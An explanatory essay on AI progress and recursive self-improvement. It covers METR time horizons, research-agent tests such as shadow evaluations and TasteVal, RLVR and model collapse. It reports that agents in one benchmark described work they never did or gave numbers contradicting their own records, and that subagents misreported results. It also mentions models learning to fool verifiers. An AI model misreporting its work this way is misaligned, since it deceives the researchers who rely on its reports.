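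- It differs enormously between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The author put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
- Length does not always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success.
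- A horizon of eight hours does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than eight hours. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.
- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complex and take people longer to fix.
- Horizons of months or years are hard to interpret. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, while people usually work together on projects that last for months.

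The author stood by the doubling time of six or seven months and the forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. If a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass 167 hours in the summer of 2027. So if the forecast was wrong, its date was probably too late.

### Half the time is not often enough

Time horizons are much shorter when a model must succeed more reliably. The invented model above has a one-hour horizon at 50% success and a 15-minute horizon at 80%. At 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, the same curve gives a horizon of 73 seconds. The 73-second figure is only an illustration, because METR cannot measure horizons at such high success rates. To measure one at 99%, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

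Running a model again after it fails does not necessarily help. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can confidently delegate the tasks it always completes if they can tell which ones those are, but otherwise they have to check everything.

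How much a model's errors matter depends on how much work it takes to check its answers. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model that is right half the time is already very useful, since its failures waste only computing power. The same model may save no time if an expert needs a day to check each answer.

### From clean tasks to real work

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by listing 16 features that make work "messy", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counting how many each of their longer tasks had. The average was 3.2 and the maximum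 was 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, even after allowing for a task's length. Nobody has shown that this pattern continues beyond the range of the data. If it did, messiness alone would make a model's success rate at least 47 percentage points lower on writing a research paper than on an average task in the suite. But models improved just as quickly on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups over about two years.

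Automatic scoring also misses some of what makes work usable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions. The comparison dates from spring 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better. Still, the near-perfect SWE-bench scores that labs now report count such changes as successes.

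In November 2026 OpenAI released data on the tasks its own employees give to its models, and Google has published similar figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR's trend. Naam used each model's score on an index of many benchmarks to estimate its METR horizon. At 80% success, the estimate was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

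Some of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR bases its times on people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of experienced staff, OpenAI might count a job as one hour that METR would count as ten. Naam also answers critics who suggest that some of the internal tasks were impossible, which would limit any model's success rate.

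A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models would make up a factor of 33 in about 18 months. Whether the gap is closing matters more, and Naam finds that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is the sceptics' best evidence on this point, but it covers only four months, and employees probably give harder tasks to better models. Kwa and colleagues used a fixed set of tasks and saw no such divergence, but none of those tasks was as messy as real research.

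Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a direct test of judgement in METR's November update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was not surprised. But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The designs are therefore improving, although the bar is evidently lower than usefulness.

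### What ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis refute

Some sceptics have made the stronger claim that models only recall or recombine what they have read and cannot reason about anything new. Chollet's ARC tests were built to examine this claim. ARC-AGI-3 places the player in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored below 1%.

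Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%. The gap of almost 30 points shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. But the rise from less than 1% to 70.3% without the adaptation still counts against the claim that models cannot handle unfamiliar problems.

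Mathematics provides an even better test, because nobody can leak the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and no model could have found the proof in its training data. That September, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender had argued that the summer's AI results were less novel than they had looked. Their argument does not apply to the proof, whatever its merits for the earlier results.

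These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what they know, and they badly weaken the position of LeCun and Marcus described earlier. Critics can still argue that the models lack a proper model of the world, but it is hard to say what this lack prevents if the models can solve problems that defeated mathematicians for more than a century.

The results do not show that success on checkable problems carries over to messy ones. ARC-AGI-3 has a definite win condition, and mathematicians can check a proof, often with a computer, so a low success rate is acceptable. In October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so more than nine in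 ten attempts produced nothing that OpenAI released. This was still a remarkable achievement. But a company that received ten business plans from a model, one of them good, would have no comparable way to find the good one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted both fields, partly because they can train models in them by trial and error with automatic scoring. Epoch AI cautioned that progress might not have accelerated in other areas.

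A problem with a checkable answer can still demand much judgement. A mathematician has to choose an approach long before there is a proof to check, and so does a model. It is therefore hard to argue that AI has no judgement outside tasks with automatic scores. Sceptics have better grounds for saying that its judgement is weaker and less reliable where feedback is slow or unclear, and for doubting that it improves there as fast as the time horizon does. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

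## Whether AI agents can do research or only its engineering

AI research takes engineering, such as writing training code and keeping experiments running. It also takes judgement about what to test, what a result means and when to give up on an idea. In its June essay, Anthropic reported that Claude could already match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much weaker at choosing goals. If agents can do only the engineering, people still have to direct every project. The most direct test is to give an agent a research question, leave it alone for several days and have an expert read what it produces.

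### What a conference acceptance is worth

Developers first tested whether AI agents can do research by submitting their papers to blind peer review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under a prior agreement. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

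Such acceptances are weak evidence, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer whose system writes papers cheaply can benefit from this noise. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would give a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, and the developer would not have to report the rejections.

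### Two questions, six days

Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led team that includes Narayanan, devised an alternative they call "shadow evaluation". Researchers who have finished a paper but not yet made it public write down its central question. An agent then works on the question without seeing the paper, and it cannot find the answer online or in its training data because the paper is not public. The researchers grade the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Having spent months on the question, they can recognise weaknesses that a hurried reviewer would miss.

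The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether researchers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits, then measure and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about a detector that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become materially less accurate on new data.

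An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 in credits for Anthropic's models, further credits for GPUs (the chips used in AI training), its own virtual computer and full access to the web. It could start subordinate agents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a referee would. The team intervened three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw (the software that let the model use tools), to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

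The reviewers rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Those signals do not work in Nguyen's own experience either, so the agent's experiments were probably right and only its conclusion went too far. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the personas paper's experiments "bizarre" and its prose "dense and heavily hedged", but gave it 3 out of 4 for originality. One result surprised Africa, which was that training a model to imitate the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more generally.

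The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, which nine of eleven collaborators had expected before the test. Both reviewers also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents began to struggle when those hypotheses failed.

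### How the agents went wrong

After more than a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs, the team identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. The reviewing agent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly answered by adding caveats. Africa wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".
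- They did not return from dead ends. The detector agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
- They had a poor sense of their resources. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five.
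- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which by itself would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The second failure may be the easiest to fix. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, labs could use their verdicts to train agents to do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewing agents had this ability, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which the agents wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. They checked studies reliably when they ran the code behind them. This shows that they can find errors, but not that they can judge whether a study without errors was worth doing.

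### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also answered the same question in their own way. Africa noted in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, which a blind reviewer could not have said. Still, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections without having seen the original papers. Bias might explain a 3 instead of a 4, but probably not scores of 1 and 2.

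The study did not compare the agents with a human researcher given the same six days. The agents' work fell short of a top conference's standard, but so would a week's work by many researchers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number.

The team also disclosed that some of its leaders are known for thinking that imminent RSI is unlikely. They released the reviews, and released the logs for cases where the original paper was already public. Before the test, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and the median was a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. Since most of them already expected failure, the result should not change anyone's mind very much, and the description of how the agents failed is more informative.

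To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset that had shifted to a new pattern, an improvement on the first run's synthetic shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. So the failures do not seem specific to one company's model or one piece of software.

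These results may well hold only for mid-2026. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, but had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not test it properly. Both companies have since released better models. Kirgis and colleagues planned a follow-up with more papers, newer models and better software. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan promised to repeat shadow evaluations regularly. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a new one.

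The nearest substitute is a benchmark from October, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026). Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for extending their own work, along with the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. The fields included plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. That standard is strict, so some of the papers may still be decent work. It is more worrying that 114 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. In the shadow evaluations, subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

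### Agents that outperformed researchers

Other experiments from 2026 look very different. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. Anthropic scored the results by the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

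The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined running time. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, though each hour cost less than $25.

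The agents did more than engineering, because they designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent that pursues a score for 800 hours may find a method that works better on the test than on the underlying problem.

A simpler test has an even more one-sided result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warned that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warned against expecting real training runs to become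 52 times faster. The comparison between models is still fair, since they all started from the same code.

### TasteVal and the design of experiments

Success in those two tests could come from good judgement or from fast coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Human experts use the same coding agent, so slower programming doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The eight tasks include choosing data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a chip commonly used for AI training.

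Jaffe and Sherburn measure what they call experimental taste by how little computing a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, so if the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, it is 2. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

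However, the quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress usually slows during a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's final score in half the time. A modest lead in quality then looks like a large lead in efficiency. Opus 5.5 did reduce the computing needed by a factor of 2.3, but that does not mean its results were 2.3 times as good.

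Models also had weaknesses that do not show in the final scores. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models are only gradually getting better at predicting an experiment's result, which can save them from running it. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that randomness allows. On the present trend they will close 90% of it around October 2030.

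Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts did not produce one either. Neither the models nor the experts had much opportunity to do so in 40 hours on one chip, so the result is weak evidence about whether automated research can produce new paradigms.

### Picking the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement during ordinary work, using sessions in which its researchers had investigated an open-ended problem with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that moment, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51%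 of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so an equally skilled colleague would probably also have made a better choice in more than half of them. Anthropic said that this was not a like-for-like comparison. In a footnote, it reported a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, in which the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these two rates held in general, researchers would have to choose badly in over two-thirds of cases for Claude to choose better than them more than half the time.

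The increase from 51% to 64% is more useful, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Even at 20%, Claude would sometimes be worth consulting, if the researcher can recognise its better suggestions.

### Judging research proposals

A researcher also has to judge ideas before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this with pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs that differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher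 would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models on general tests of agents, did no better and scored near chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But these results show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in TasteVal.

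A commenter on LessWrong objected that the comparison in *TASTE* was unfair because the researchers had talked to one another and the models had not. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A reply granted both facts but argued that it was more principled to vary how much reasoning a model does. Baig and colleagues had also removed the close calls, which helped the models, but the models still did poorly on the rest.

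It is less clear that the models were wrong. TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. Agreement among the experts rose from 53% to 77% after they discussed the proposals, partly because of the filtering, but they may have just persuaded each other rather than found the truth. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on the other pairs models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. Labs might be able to correct this through training.

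### Who sets the goal, and whether a score exists

Claude Opus 4.8 designed experiments nearly as well as a specialist on TasteVal, where it had a number to improve. Its compute multiplier was 0.84 (confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78), close to that of the best expert on each task. The same model wrote the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations, where it had no such number, so differences between model generations cannot explain the gap between these results.

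A score shows a researcher when an approach has failed, whether a change has helped and how much work remains. The agents in the shadow evaluations judged these things badly. Without a score, a researcher also has to decide what evidence would settle the question, and the agents did this poorly even though humans had supplied the question. So an agent can fail for lack of a score even when it doesn't have to choose its own goal.

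Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four of their tasks by hiding the score and how it worked, but not the fact that it existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. If the effect is real, hiding the score roughly halves a model's efficiency, which is serious but much less than total failure.

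The two models fell by similar proportions, so this test gives no evidence that progress is slower when the score is hidden. Both tried to build their own measure of success. Opus 4.5 mostly took test examples from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. This is an improvement in the skill that the shadow evaluations found missing, although designing a measure for a well-defined task is easier than deciding what a paper should be about.

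There is less evidence on how well AI agents choose research goals. *TastyBench*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a goal) from tactical taste (choosing how to reach it). TasteVal measures only tactical taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This finding comes from political economy and may not apply to AI research, but it fits Anthropic's description of where Claude is weak.

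Tasks described as "open-ended" also differ in how easily success can be checked. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single debugging setting responsible in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. Claude wasn't told where to look, but it was easy to see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such clear sign of whether their work had succeeded.

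Agents also do poorly at some kinds of engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Such code is probably easier to test than most research is to judge, so a clear measure of success is not always enough for agents to do a task well.

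Labs can avoid part of the problem by having people set the goals and design the scoring, as in Anthropic's experiment with weak and strong models. How far this can take them depends on how much of frontier research can be given goals and scores in this way, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that rapid progress on verifiable tasks will lead to broad self-improvement, but their experiment did not test that.

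## Whether self-improvement can produce new ideas

Training against automatic scores has driven much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics. Many sceptics accept this but doubt that a system can learn anything fundamentally new from its own attempts. If they are right, AI could keep getting better at what it already does and still depend on people for important new ideas.

### What an improvement loop needs

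In a self-improvement loop, a system repeatedly proposes a change, gets a signal of whether the result is better, and keeps the change if it is. It can change an answer, the software around a model, or the model's weights. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for more edits. AlphaEvolve has found faster code for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in AI training, and Google has used AlphaEvolve's discoveries in its AI infrastructure.

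Proposals are easy to generate, even at random, so most of the difficulty lies in telling which ones are improvements. More than 20 years ago, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent. Schlak (2026) writes in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that such proofs are very hard to construct.

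Current systems rely on weaker signals. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals from most to least reliable:

- formal proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs
- tests that run a program, which can miss errors
- the verdicts of another trained model, which a system can learn to fool
- the model's own confidence, which costs almost nothing and is the easiest to game

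One review describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. In the papers it covers, loops with more reliable signals achieved more, though the review calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside information. The amount they changed their answers fell by 55% over those rounds, but a single outside check in the third round made the changes larger again.

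Salvaggio uses this argument to ask what counts as the "self" in self-improvement. If a model learns from tests, whoever or whatever supplies the tests is part of the system that improves.

This is a good argument that a loop needs an outside signal, but the signal does not have to come from a person. People can write a proof checker once and use it on any number of proofs, and an experiment can reveal something nobody knew. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement, grants that the share of human-written material could approach zero as long as some independent test of correctness remains. AI research has many such tests, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it has no comparable test of whether a question is worth asking. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation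 on self-improving AI at Stanford before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that verification is "the real gap".

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Labs now train models with a loop called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a common version, it works like this:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
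2. Have the model make several attempts, often eight.
3. Score each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. Compare each score with the group's average: advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation.
5. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
6. Repeat with the adjusted model and other problems.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody shows the model a solution, and if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Sceptics base their argument on this, since the model seems to learn only from solutions it can already find.

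Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 25%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

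Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, one base model solved about 9% more of the problems in a mathematics benchmark than its trained version. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that lucky guesses did not explain the result. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended what it could solve.

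Later work has weakened this conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argued that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and make it lose rare solutions to other problems. The researchers followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and penalised the failures, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

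It is hard to say whether those solutions were new or just very rare. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In principle a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "new" can only mean too rare to find in practice.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) extended the limit more clearly in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with RLVR. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas came from the teacher, and a lab with the world's best model has no better model to learn from. It would need human experts or perhaps the same model with far more time to think.

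Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that RLVR seems to build from scratch, while *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes a model's output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), results often conflict because the base models differed in how well they already suited the task.

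Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to sharpen existing abilities and sometimes to add new ones. The evidence comes from small open models (7 to 32 billion parameters in Yue and colleagues' study), so this finding may not hold for the much larger training runs at frontier labs.

Sharpening may also be enough to produce a good deal of originality. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. Solutions that the model almost never found become common, and the next round of training can build on them. A new proof can also consist of familiar steps in a combination that nobody had tried, and AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

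### When every copy has the same ideas

A lab can run thousands of copies of its best model, but they may all try the same things. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such copies to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that amplification needs varied input. Lambert similarly argues in Interconnects that because the models are so alike, they draw on the same range of solutions, and each additional agent contributes less.

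The RLVR experiments help measure this effect, since 256 attempts by one model are much like 256 copies working separately. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that the base model's attempts together solved 78.5% of a set of olympiad problems. After standard reinforcement learning, the model's attempts together solved 68.7%, even though each attempt was more likely to succeed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the lost solutions are often the ones that repeated attempts would have found, so the loss matters most to agents that search widely.

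This convergence is partly a result of how labs train their models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues developed a method that mostly ignores problems the model can already solve. It raised the success rate of a single attempt from 28.5% to 37.1% while keeping the combined figure at 78.5%. Chen, Wang and Qu describe other researchers who mix different models or keep an archive of unusual solutions, but also report that models left to talk to one another drift towards the same few topics, and that systems which set their own problems tend to settle on a narrow range.

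Salvaggio also cites the shadow evaluations, in which agents did not recover from dead ends. That is evidence that single agents stick with failing approaches, but it is little evidence about whether many copies would have had the same ideas.

### Model collapse

In 2024, the best-known argument against self-improvement was that models deteriorate when they train on their own output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this "model collapse". Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor cannot pass it on. Over many generations, the output becomes increasingly uniform.

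Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in a small language model by training each generation on text from the previous one. Performance fell, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

Selecting among a model's answers also helps, because a model can produce good answers that it doesn't rate as the most likely. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. When the model produced 50 candidate answers, the best one was accurate to within 1% in 60.4% of cases, but the one the model rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2%.

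An imperfect verifier can be enough to fix this. In Feng and colleagues' idealised theory, with unlimited data, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong examples before selection stays below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Here φ is the chance that the verifier keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If it keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones, *p*\* is 75%. Correct examples need only outnumber wrong ones among those the verifier keeps. But a stronger model is not always a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues trained on news summaries written by Llama 2, a language model from Meta, selection by the newer Llama 3 gave worse results than selection by Llama 2.

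Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still consider collapse inevitable in loops that use only synthetic data. Loops that also use real data stay stable if the synthetic share remains below a limit that depends on the task. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough. But a lab that keeps its old data and checks its new data can avoid the classic form of collapse, so that form is no longer a good reason to expect progress to stop.

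### Whether a leap needs a new paradigm

In Interconnects, Lambert expects AI to make the industry extremely good at "hill climbing", or improving a known approach step by step. He doubts that this will bring the shifts needed for new kinds of AI, such as systems that keep learning after training. His objection does not depend on collapse. He compares the current excitement with the enthusiasm during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, for AutoML, which used automatic search to choose a model's architecture and settings. He writes that the AutoML hype "never translated into changing my job".

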